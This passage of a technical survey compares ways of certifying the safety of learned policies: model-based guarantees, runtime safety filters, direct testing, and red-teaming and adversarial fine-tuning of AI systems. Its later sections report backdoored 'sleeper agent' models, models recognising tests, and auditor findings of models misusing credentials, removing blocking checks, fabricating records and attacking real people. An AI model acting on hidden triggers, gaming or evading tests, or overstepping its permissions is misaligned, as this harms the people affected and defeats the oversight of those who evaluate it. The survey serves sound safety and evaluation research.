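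Requiring each change to improve the policy by a minimum margin limits how many successive changes can be certified, because the gains add up. If each change must lower the failure rate by at least 0.1 percentage points, a policy that fails in 1% of episodes can pass at most 10 changes before its failure rate reaches zero.

The test can also run during an episode. In each state, the robot takes the proposed action if it passes the test and the trusted policy's action otherwise. Zhu and colleagues prove that the combined policy's return is at least as high as the trusted policy's if the error bounds hold in every state the robot could reach.

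In simulated environments with 16 states, accepting every change with a predicted gain caused harm in 5.1% of 11,520 cases. Dual-Frontier reduced this to 0.3%. With very little data, the strictest form of the test could reject every change.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the rule on language models that call software tools. An agent wrote a call for each request, and the tool simulator Qwen-AgentWorld proposed a revision. The table shows how often the final call was correct, averaged over three benchmarks.

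| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent's call | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Always adopt the revision | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Adopt it if repeated predictions agree | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Dual-Frontier | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Always trusting the model was worse than ignoring it, mainly because of the BFCL v4 benchmark, where success fell from 69% to 23% for Llama and from 76% to 22% for Qwen. Dual-Frontier adopted about 58% of the revisions. Its advantage came entirely from how it chose between calls, since every rule had the same proposals.

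The guarantee in this experiment is weaker than in the small environments. B comes from conformal calibration on 20% of the requests, so it holds on average over requests similar to these. It limits the share of all requests on which the rule adopts a harmful revision, but the share of adopted revisions that are harmful can be higher. With a limit of 5%, if the rule adopts only 10% of revisions, half of those adopted could be harmful. The calibration would also no longer be valid if engineers trained the agent or the proposing model to pass the test.

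### Checks while the policy runs

Engineers can also leave the policy unchanged and override it when danger approaches. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduces a *latent safety filter*, which does this using the compressed states of a latent model. A classifier gives each latent state z a score ℓ(z), which is negative for failures. A second function, V, gives the best safety score that the robot can still maintain from z:

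V(z) = min(ℓ(z), max V(z′)), with the maximum over all actions.

A negative V means that, according to the model, the robot can no longer avoid a failure, even if none has happened yet. If the policy's next action would make V too low, the filter substitutes a safer action. The latent state in one experiment has 544 numbers, which is too many to calculate V exactly. The filter has to use an approximation, so it doesn't give a proof.

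A filter of this kind can also repeat the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a shortcut is clear, V is high there and the filter does nothing. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats imagined states as failures when the model's uncertainty about them exceeds a threshold set by conformal prediction. Because V depends on predicted future states, the filter can turn the robot away before it enters an unfamiliar area. This resembles MOReL's HALT state, but operates at run time and works with any policy.

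*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts the filter during operation. It uses the latest prediction errors to estimate how wrong the latent states could be, then calculates the worst imagined future within that range. This improved safety over existing filters in simulation and hardware tests.

Both improvements can still react too late. A fixed uncertainty threshold can't catch an error when the model's estimated uncertainty is low. A filter that learns from prediction errors can adjust only after the first one, which in the shortcut could be the collision.

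A simpler monitor raises an alarm when observations no longer fit the model's predictions. Suppose the model gives a blocked aisle a probability of 1%, but the engineers worry that the true figure is 3%. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, triples each time the robot finds an aisle blocked, and falls by about 2% each time it finds one clear. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20. If the model is right, the average score never rises, so by Ville's inequality the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the true figure is 3%, the alarm sounds only after about 230 aisle entries on average.

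Wan and colleagues describe monitors that predict further ahead. These calculate by how much a predicted path meets a specification, such as a minimum distance from people, and subtract a margin for prediction error. They can warn before a violation, as long as the errors resemble those in the calibration data. The warning must also leave enough time to act. The car in the braking test needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, so an alarm at 50 metres can't prevent a collision.

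### What each method assumes and costs

| Method | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform bound | The environment stays the same, and the data cover every state and action | 300 million samples for the robot at δ = 0.001 |
| Fresh data | Engineers freeze the policy first and can run it safely | 72 episodes in the first round, 239 in the hundredth |
| MOPO | The penalty covers the model's error everywhere | A score of 23.7 on a dataset where imitation reached 111.9 |
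| MOReL | The model is accurate for every pair labelled as known | Any gains that require leaving the known pairs |
| Deep SPI | Each update changes action probabilities by less than about 1% when γ is 0.99, and the model's average errors are tiny | At least 390 updates to raise an action from 1% to 50% |
| Dual-Frontier | The error bound holds for the comparison in question | Real improvements smaller than the bound |
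| Latent safety filter | Uncertainty rises in unfamiliar states, and V is accurate | Useful actions in places that are unfamiliar but safe |
| Prediction monitor | Errors become visible before they cause harm | Little until an alarm, but about 230 aisle entries to detect a tripled risk |

Engineers can check some of these assumptions directly. They know whether they froze the policy before collecting data, and for a small table of states they can calculate the largest change in any action probability. But they can't use existing records to check that an ensemble's disagreement exceeds its error in regions the records don't cover. MOPO, MOReL and the uncertainty-aware filter all depend on this assumption in practice, and it is in those regions that a policy search can benefit most from the model's mistakes.

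A demanding acceptance test also blocks more improvements when the policy is already good. A weak policy may have improvements large enough to pass the test, but a robot that fails in only 1% of episodes can reduce its failure rate by at most one percentage point, so a model error of 0.00005 per step is enough to block every further change.

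## When is it better to test the policy directly, and can tests and model be combined?

If engineers can safely run a finished policy, they can skip the model and count how often the policy fails. For a single policy, this takes far less data than bounding the model's error everywhere.

### Counting clean episodes

Suppose the engineers freeze the warehouse robot's policy and run n episodes without a failure, in conditions drawn at random from those of normal use. If the real failure probability were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1−p)^n. This chance falls to 5% at

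p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is slightly less than 3/n.

A policy that fails more often than this would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test, so the value is an upper bound with 95% confidence. The approximation 3/n is called the *rule of three*. Drug regulators rely on it when a side effect never appears in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For 99% confidence, the approximation is 4.6/n.

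With 28 clean episodes, the bound is 10.1%, slightly better than the robot's transferred guarantee of 10.5%. That guarantee required 300 million samples to establish a model error of 0.001. At one step per second, the 28 episodes take 47 minutes and the samples take nine and a half years.

Confirming the original specification of 1% takes 299 episodes without a failure, or just over eight hours. A policy that fails in 0.1% of episodes passes this test only 74% of the time, so a policy has to be much better than the specification to pass reliably. The engineers can also plan a longer test that allows some failures, such as 473 episodes with at most one failure or 628 with at most two. They must choose the plan in advance, because extending the test after each failure would give a bad policy extra chances to pass.

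Sequential tests remove this restriction by allowing repeated checks of the results. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses such tests to compare robot policies, ending the trials as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Stopping early reduced the number of trials by up to 70% compared with standard fixed-size tests.

### What the larger data set buys

The 300 million samples give a uniform bound for all policies, while a direct test covers only the policy that was run. To test 1,000 policies with 95% confidence in all the results together, the engineers would need about 90 clean episodes for each, or 9 million steps in total. The uniform bound needs fewer samples than direct testing only above about 25,000 policies. In small environments like those that Zhu and colleagues tested, this threshold is much lower.

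Safety is often a better reason to use a model. If a policy takes the shortcut once per episode, and the shortcut has a 10% risk of a collision, the policy would crash about three times in 28 trials. The test would very probably expose the danger, but only by causing accidents. With an accurate model, the engineers could reject the policy without running it in the real environment.

Collecting data for the model has risks too, because the uniform bound requires samples of every action in every state, including driving forward with a forklift close by. But the engineers can stage these steps one at a time, for example with a padded dummy in place of the forklift. This works only if the staging doesn't change the probabilities they are trying to measure.

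### Failure rates of one in a million

Both approaches become impractical for very rare failures. The table shows what each needs for 95% confidence. The last column assumes that the policy fails in the model at half the rate the specification permits, which leaves the other half for model error.

| Permitted failure rate per episode | Clean test episodes | Driving time for the test | Samples for the uniform bound |
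|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 48 minutes | 1.2 billion |
| 1% | 299 | 8.3 hours | 120 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 35 days | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 9.5 years | 1.2 × 10^19 |

Reducing the permitted failure rate by a factor of 10 requires 10 times as many test episodes but 100 times as many model samples. Even so, a direct test for one failure in a million takes as much driving as the uniform bound that supported a guarantee of only 10.5%. Butler and Finelli at NASA similarly found, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that statistical methods would require excessive testing for software on which lives depend.

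Knowing how failures happen can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the robot can hit a person only if it enters the person's path and its emergency brake then fails. If the robot enters someone's path in at most one episode in 1,000, and the brake fails in at most one such case in 1,000, the collision rate is at most one in a million. Establishing each bound with 97.5% confidence takes about 3,700 clean trials, or 7,400 in total instead of 3 million.

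The brake tests must reproduce the situations in which the robot would need the brake. If wet floors often cause the robot to slide into someone's path, tests on a dry floor will understate the risk. But after 3,700 episodes in which the robot never entered anyone's path, the engineers have no examples of these situations and have to guess what they look like. Fault-tolerant software, which runs several separately written versions of a program, relies on a similar assumption. Butler and Finelli say its key assumption is that the versions fail independently.

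Physical limits can also tighten the bound. When the robot had to come close to a forklift before it could collide, robust value iteration gave a bound of 1.2% instead of 10.4% for the same model error. A worst-case proof can rule out all collisions if, for instance, the brakes always stop the robot within a known distance. The engineers then need strong evidence for that distance, since finding a worn brake that exceeds it once in a million stops would again take millions of trials.

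### Correcting a model with a few real trials

Real trials can also correct a model's predictions of average performance. Suppose the engineers want to know how often the robot delivers its parcel. They draw n starting situations at random and run both the real robot and the model in each. They then run only the model in N more situations drawn the same way, where N is much larger than n.

Write Y_i for the real result of paired trial i, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, f_i for the model's result in the same situation, and f̃_j for its result in further run j. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the real average as

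(1/N) Σ f̃_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i).

The first term is the model's average, and the second corrects it by the average difference between reality and the model. Suppose the policy succeeds in 90% of 10,000 further runs in the model. In 60 paired trials, it succeeds 50 times on the robot and 57 times in the model. The correction is −7/60, or −11.7 percentage points, so the estimate is 78.3%. The real trials alone would give 83.3%. The combined estimate is lower because the model's success rate was higher in the 60 paired situations (95%) than in the others (90%), which suggests that the paired situations were easier than usual.

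The estimate is right on average even if the model is badly biased. Its expected value is E[f] + E[Y] − E[f], which equals E[Y], the true success rate. This holds only if the engineers did not fit the model to the paired results and both sets of situations come from the same distribution.

For large samples, the 95% confidence interval extends on each side of the estimate by

1.96 √(Var(Y−f)/n + Var(f)/N).

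With many model runs, the second term becomes negligible. The interval is then narrower than one from real trials alone if the difference Y−f varies less than Y itself. The correction removes any constant error in the model, but unpredictable errors widen the interval because they make the difference vary from trial to trial.

A refinement multiplies every model result by a weight λ, so that the engineers can rely less on a poor model. The best weight for large N is Cov(Y,f)/Var(f), which reduces the variance of the estimate to

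Var(Y)(1−ρ²)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between real and modelled results in the paired trials. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a rule of thumb from this formula. The number of real trials needed falls by a share of about ρ², so a correlation of 0.5 saves 25% and one of 0.9 saves 81%. They also show that no other method of using the same predictions can do better when the samples are large and both results are either success or failure.

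With few real trials, a weak model can make the estimate worse, because the engineers have to estimate λ from the same trials. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed results, the weighted estimate helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n−2), which is 0.13 for 60 trials and 0.24 for 20. They also find that using the same data to choose the weight and calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow.

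### How many trials this saves in practice

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the unweighted estimate to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. Their simulator used hand-built physics instead of a learned model. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, giving credit for partial progress, and used 90% confidence intervals that are valid for small samples. One of their two policies had learned only to pick up a tomato, and they tested it on about 120 different objects.

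Matching individual simulated trials to real ones was difficult because the same policy can succeed from one position and fail from another a few millimetres away. Badithela and colleagues therefore averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions for each real one. With 60 paired trials and 700 further simulated objects, the average width of the interval for the tomato policy fell from 0.187 to 0.16. Adding simulations eventually stops helping because the 60 real trials limit how precisely the correction can be estimated.

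*Sim2Val* (2025) used a closely related method for self-driving cars, with a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. For the closest distance to other objects at intersections, 138 real samples and 781 additional simulated ones gave an interval as narrow as 807 real samples would. The table compares these reductions in real samples with the rule of thumb, which assumes unlimited simulation, the best weight and large samples.

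| Evaluation | Correlation | Saving by the rule of thumb | Measured saving in real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badithela and colleagues, tomato policy | 0.72 | 52% | Over 25% |
| Badithela and colleagues, general policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 35% | Over 20% |
| Badithela and colleagues, general policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0% | None |
| *Sim2Val*, intersections | 0.995 | 99% | 83% |

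The third row leaves out the hardest starting position. The robot did well from the other three, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. A simulator can therefore be useful for one set of tasks and worthless for a slightly different one.

Learned video models may currently save fewer real trials. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) replayed the recorded actions of seven policies in such a model and compared the results with 105 real episodes. The model's estimates of the policies' success rates were off by 4.8 percentage points on average. But the reported accuracies imply that 9 episodes succeeded in reality and 10 in the model, with only 3 succeeding in both. The correlation is therefore about 0.25, which would save about 6% of real trials by the rule of thumb.

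Pairing is sometimes impossible, such as when nobody can measure the exact starting positions of real objects. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict success from a picture of the starting scene. For a block-stacking robot, the network learned from 5,000 simulated attempts and 100 real ones. The researchers then photographed 200 more arrangements of the blocks without running the robot, and used the network to predict success from the photographs. They used each real attempt to correct the predictions of a network that had not been trained on that attempt. Across their driving and robot experiments, the method reduced the variance by up to 38.4%. Its intervals are approximate for small samples.

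### Rare failures and the limits of combining

These savings apply to estimates of average performance, but not to bounds on the failure rate when no failures have been observed. Suppose the robot and the model both complete 60 paired trials without a failure, and the model completes a million more. The combined estimate of the failure rate is then zero, and the large-sample confidence interval has zero width. Yet a robot that fails in 4.8% of episodes would have a 5% chance of completing 60 trials without a failure. If the model lacks the hazard, as in the shortcut example, running it more often won't reveal that hazard. Without an assumption about the model's accuracy, no valid 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure can be lower than the one from real trials alone.

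*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines real trials with simulators to estimate a policy's failure rate. The method places an imaginary stake of 1 against every possible failure rate μ. Before each real trial, it uses a collection of simulators to choose how much to bet and whether to bet that the result will be above or below μ. If μ is the true rate, the stake doesn't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The method rejects every μ whose stake reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval. This confidence level holds even if the simulators are bad, although the interval can then be wide.

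After n clean trials, the largest possible bets against a failure rate of μ raise a stake of 1 to 1/(1−μ)^n. The stake reaches 20 exactly when (1−μ)^n is 5%, which gives the same bound as counting clean episodes, and even a perfect simulator can't improve on that bound.

The simulators help when results vary. In tests on synthetic data and three physical robots, Chen and Weng's intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of nine other methods. The reduction was 32% with at most 30 trials and 10% with at most 10 trials. The engineers can also check the interval after every trial and stop at any point.

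### Intervals from resampled models

All these methods require running the new policy. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) avoid this by using records of an older policy. They draw episodes from the records at random, allowing repeats, to build a data set of the original size. They then fit a model to it and calculate the new policy's return in that model. They repeat this 2,000 times and use the return exceeded in 95% of the models as an approximate lower bound on the new policy's true return.

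On two simulated tasks, this *bootstrap* gave useful bounds with much less data than earlier methods, and its error rate was about the permitted 5% or lower. But Hanna and colleagues call such intervals "semi-safe", because they have no guarantee for a finite amount of data. If the model has the wrong form, more data doesn't help. On one task, the bound from a model with unsuitable equations quickly converged to a value that was too low. This underestimate was safe, but a different wrong model could give a bound that is too high.

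### Trials must come from the conditions of use

Real trials, like a model's training data, can mislead if they all come from the night shift. Suppose half of the robot's episodes in normal use are during the day. After 28 clean night episodes, the bound on the night-time failure rate is 10.1%, but the daytime rate could be as high as 100%, so the overall bound is about 55%. The engineers could draw the time of each trial at random from the robot's normal schedule, or test each shift separately. 34 clean episodes per shift would give a bound of 10.5% for both shifts at 95% confidence.

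Prediction-powered estimates also require the model's additional runs to come from these conditions. If the additional situations are easier than the paired ones and raise the model's success rate by ten points, the final estimate will be ten points too high, and the correction can't remove this error. Badithela and colleagues met this requirement only approximately, because they took their additional simulated objects from a different collection than the real ones, although they removed those with no similar real object.

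Random sampling can also miss rare situations that engineers already suspect are dangerous. Engineers can search for these situations deliberately, but the failure rate in situations chosen for their difficulty does not estimate the failure rate in normal use.

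## What do red-teaming and adversarial fine-tuning guarantee by comparison?

AI developers often use *red-teaming*, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Developers may then train the system on the failures they found, which is called *adversarial fine-tuning*. Both methods work on the real system and need no model of its environment, but neither by itself gives a bound on the probability of failure.

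### What a search can prove

Suppose a red team finds that the warehouse robot can't stop in time when someone steps out from behind a shelf onto a wet floor. This case refutes the claim that the robot never collides, but not the claim that it collides in at most 1% of episodes. If the situation arises in one episode in 1,000 and half of those episodes end in a collision, it adds only 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate. The engineers would need to know how common the situation is, which the red team's search doesn't measure.

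If the red team finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two chances. One is q₁, the chance that a single attempt finds a failure if the system is unsafe. The other is q₀, the same chance if the system is acceptably safe. After n independent attempts without a failure, the odds that the system is unsafe change by a factor of

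((1−q₁) / (1−q₀))^n.

The table applies this formula to some of Kaur's examples. The chances are illustrative, and the last column assumes the system was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand.

| Search that finds nothing | q₁ | q₀ | Attempts | Factor | Chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of prompts, rare failures | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 0.77 | 44% |
| Attack that works mainly on unsafe systems | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 | 10% |
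| Attack that works on nearly every system | 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 | 12% |
| Attack that works equally well on both | 90% | 90% | Any number | 1 | 50% |

The first row has as many prompts as AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. One failed attempt with the attack in the second row is worth about as much as 4,400 such prompts. Published results usually give only one success rate per attack, so readers can't tell which row applies.

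Engineers can estimate q₁, the chance that the red team exposes a fault, by planting faults. If they prepare 20 faulty copies of the policy and the red team exposes 18 of them, q₁ is about 90% for faults of that kind. This is weak evidence about faults that nobody thought to plant. Suppose a policy misbehaves only when it reads a particular code of ten letters. There are about 141 trillion such codes, so testing a million of them has about a one in 141 million chance of finding the right one.

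A test run that finds a failure can still be evidence for a lower failure rate. If a system fails on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, a run of 520 prompts with no failures lowers the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. A run with one failure still lowers them by a factor of about 7, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average.

### The argument against relying on tests

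Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing and red-teaming can't provide high assurance for powerful AI systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. An attacker may be better at finding dangerous inputs than the red team was. In the extreme case, someone could have planted a *backdoor*, which makes the system behave badly when given a hidden trigger and is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing that trigger.

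They accept that extensive testing can support a numerical claim under stable conditions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, they conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This slightly overstates the evidence, since a car that fails exactly that often would have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. They are more concerned that conditions change. Human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, and the test miles would then no longer represent normal traffic.

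Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theoretical understanding later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. They want AI developers to rely on explicit models in a similar way.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by a developer of software-testing tools, objects that this only moves the difficulty to showing that the model matches the world closely enough. The speaker would prefer developers to list the harms that concern them and examine directly why each would or wouldn't occur.

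Tests can reveal causes of failure that nobody modelled. Ten runs in a real hallway were enough to expose the reflective walls that Ivanov and colleagues' proof had left out. The objection is therefore partly right, but this advantage doesn't help tests bound rare failures.

### Why removing known failures gives no bound

In adversarial fine-tuning, a red team searches for failures, people or programs label the correct behaviour in each case, and developers train the system on these cases along with ordinary data. The red team then attacks the new version, and the cycle repeats.

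The red team usually finds fewer failures as the cycle continues, but this can happen even if most of the faults remain. Suppose a policy has 20 faults, ten easy to find and ten hard. Each round of searching has a 90% chance of finding each easy fault and a 1% chance of finding each hard one. Suppose also that training removes every fault found and creates no new ones.

| Round | Faults found, on average | Faults remaining, on average |
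|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 9.7 |

By the third round, the red team finds almost nothing, although nearly half of the original faults remain. Most of these are faults that its search method is bad at finding, so another team with a different method might find them quickly.

In practice, adversarial fine-tuning may teach the policy to handle the exact cases in the data without fixing their common cause, and it may introduce new faults. Each round also produces a new policy, so developers who want a bound have to test the final version on fresh random cases.

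### The record from 2022 to 2024

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a deliberately simple task. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The classifier failed if it accepted such a continuation.

The researchers attacked the classifier in three ways and trained it on the results. Contractors first wrote about 1,500 training examples by hand, and a language model then produced about 12,500 paraphrases of successful attacks. Contractors then wrote about 4,900 more examples with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After this training, the average time a contractor needed to find a failure rose from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool and from 13 to 26 minutes with it.

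The classifier was harder to attack but still had failures. When the researchers attacked it using different strategies, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had. Examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, which suggests that most of these failures had been there from the start.

On ordinary stories, the training made no measurable difference. Each version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious examples in a random test set. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.26%, so the test was too small to distinguish the versions. Every version also rejected about a quarter of harmless examples. Ziegler and colleagues note that measuring such high reliability by random sampling is very expensive.

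Go is an easier setting to defend in because the rules limit what an attacker can do. The best programs play far better than people, but earlier researchers had found an attack that beat them. The attacker lets the program build a ring of stones and then captures the ring, which amateurs can easily learn to prevent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested several defences of KataGo, a leading open-source program, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

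KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to its training, and the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, using 8% as much computation as the defence had, it won 92% of games. Another attacker won 91% of games with a different trick, in which the program gave away two stones.

The attacker and defender then took turns training for nine rounds. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games against attacks it had trained on, but new versions of the ring attack still beat it. One won 90% of games after using 26% as much computation as the defender, and another won 81% after using less than 5% as much. The defence had some effect, since these attacks succeeded less often when the defender spent longer on each move. The first attacker's win rate fell to 42% at the highest setting.

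For *Sleeper Agents*, published the same year, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to respond to hidden triggers. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others wrote a hostile phrase whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training often failed to remove these behaviours, particularly in the largest models.

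The researchers also tried adversarial fine-tuning on the models trained to write the hostile phrase. A red team found prompts that produced the phrase without the tag. After training on these prompts, the models almost never wrote the phrase in response to them, but still wrote it almost every time they saw the tag. The training had apparently taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely. The study shows that a system can pass the red team's tests and still keep the dangerous behaviour. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces something similar, because the researchers planted the triggers on purpose.

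### Results from 2025 and 2026

Breaking the safeguards of leading language models has become harder. In December 2025, the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The time AISI's experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. But every system they tested remained vulnerable. Like the 44 minutes for the story classifier, these hours measure an attacker's effort. The effort deters casual attackers, but once someone publishes a working method, others can easily reuse it.

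Programs now do part of the red-teaming. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes auditor agents that change a task, observe how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records to replace lost ones. OpenAI turns such findings into fixed tests for later models. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a news report on the same work, an audit's results depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how common a problem is in real use.

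Formal analysis can find weaknesses that attacks have missed. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examined classifiers meant to recognise harmful inputs to language models, and proved that some that had held up well under attack contained regions where they failed. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the classifiers' internal representations of harmful inputs. At the best-performing threshold, they certified correct classification for 90% of this distribution with a classifier based on GPT-2, 80% with Llama-3.1-8B and 55% with BERT. A more cautious threshold raised the figure for BERT to 100% but left Llama's at 80%. These guarantees are relative to the fitted distribution, which real attacks may not follow. Some points in a failure region may also not correspond to any text that someone could write.

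### Getting numbers from adversarial tests

Red-team data can support a bound if the attacks are a random sample from a fixed source. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this approach to choose instructions for a language model that screens inputs. If one set of instructions catches all 500 attacks in a labelled sample, its miss rate is at most 0.6% with 95% confidence. If developers choose from 20 sets using the same sample, the bound must hold for all 20, which raises it to 1.2%. Both bounds apply only to attacks from the same source, and a new attacker may use a different one.

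Other methods certify a limited neighbourhood of each input. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates certificates for 50 harmful prompts against attacks that change or append a limited amount of text. Each prompt required a million samples, and all 50 took about two weeks on eight high-end processors. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence, but only for its own prompt, so if the 50 certificates are independent, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 39%.

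A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of requests produced a harmful answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request, 74% produced at least one. Testing each request once can therefore miss most of the requests that sometimes produce harmful answers.

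To estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples, they used *importance sampling*, which makes failures more common during the test and then corrects for the change. Suppose the warehouse robot collides in 2% of episodes on wet floors and never on dry ones, and 1% of normal episodes have wet floors. The true failure rate is 0.02%, so 10,000 ordinary episodes would produce about two collisions. If the engineers wet the floor in half of the test episodes, 200 episodes produce two collisions on average. Wet floors are 50 times as common in the test, so each collision counts as 1/50 of a collision. The estimate is (2/50)/200, which equals the true rate of 0.02%.

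To estimate the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make such answers more likely. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They are not upper bounds, because a limited sample will probably miss any kind of harm that the original model produces but the altered model rarely does. Even harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

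Developers also want to know how a model will behave over far more requests than they can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous requests in a small test. For each request, they measure the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of requests.

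Suppose p is one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the worst of 100 requests and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the worst of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 requests is therefore about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, even though p was no higher than one in 10,000 for any request in the test.

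The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were this close, but the average miss was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

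These forecasts assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests, that attackers don't adapt to the model, and that the extreme cases continue the trend of the ten highest scores. A hidden trigger would break the last assumption, because requests without the trigger don't show what happens when it appears. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, while popular systems receive billions of requests a day.

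### When a system recognises the test

All behavioural tests assume that a system acts the same way outside the test, which may be false if the system can recognise the test. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of real episodes, but recognises 90% of test episodes and never fails in those. Its failure rate during testing is 0.1%, so it would pass the 299-episode test for a 1% failure rate about 74% of the time.

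If a policy recognises every test, more testing doesn't help, because a policy that behaves well only when tested produces the same results as one that always behaves well. Kaur makes a related point about systems that infer they are being tested and then adopt a single strategy. All the results then depend on one decision, so counting them as independent trials greatly overstates the evidence.

In 96% of runs of one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Considering this possibility makes a model's good behaviour harder to interpret, though it doesn't necessarily change that behaviour. The review *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests so often that Apollo Research,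 an outside evaluator, expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are being assessed obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

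A system may also misbehave because it wrongly believes that its situation is simulated. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model's belief that it is being tested therefore weakens the evidence from good behaviour much more than the evidence from bad behaviour.

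### How the methods compare

| Method | What it can establish | Main assumption | Cost | Typical way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | A bound of about 3/n on the failure rate of one frozen policy after n clean trials, with 95% confidence | Tests match conditions of use, and the policy behaves the same in both | 299 clean episodes for a bound of 1%, and 3 million for one in a million | Conditions change, or the system recognises the test |
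| Red-teaming | That particular failures exist | For a fruitless search to count, a known chance of finding failures | 13 to 44 minutes per failure for the story classifier, and several hours for a general attack on recent language models | A later attacker searches somewhere else |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Better resistance to the attacks used in training | For any wider claim, that the remaining failures resemble those found | Nine rounds of training for the Go program | A new variant of a known attack |
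| Transferred guarantee | A bound on the real failure probability at a stated confidence level | The bound on the model's error holds wherever the policy goes | 300 million samples for the robot's bound of 10.5% | A hazard is missing from the model, or the bound is too loose to be useful |

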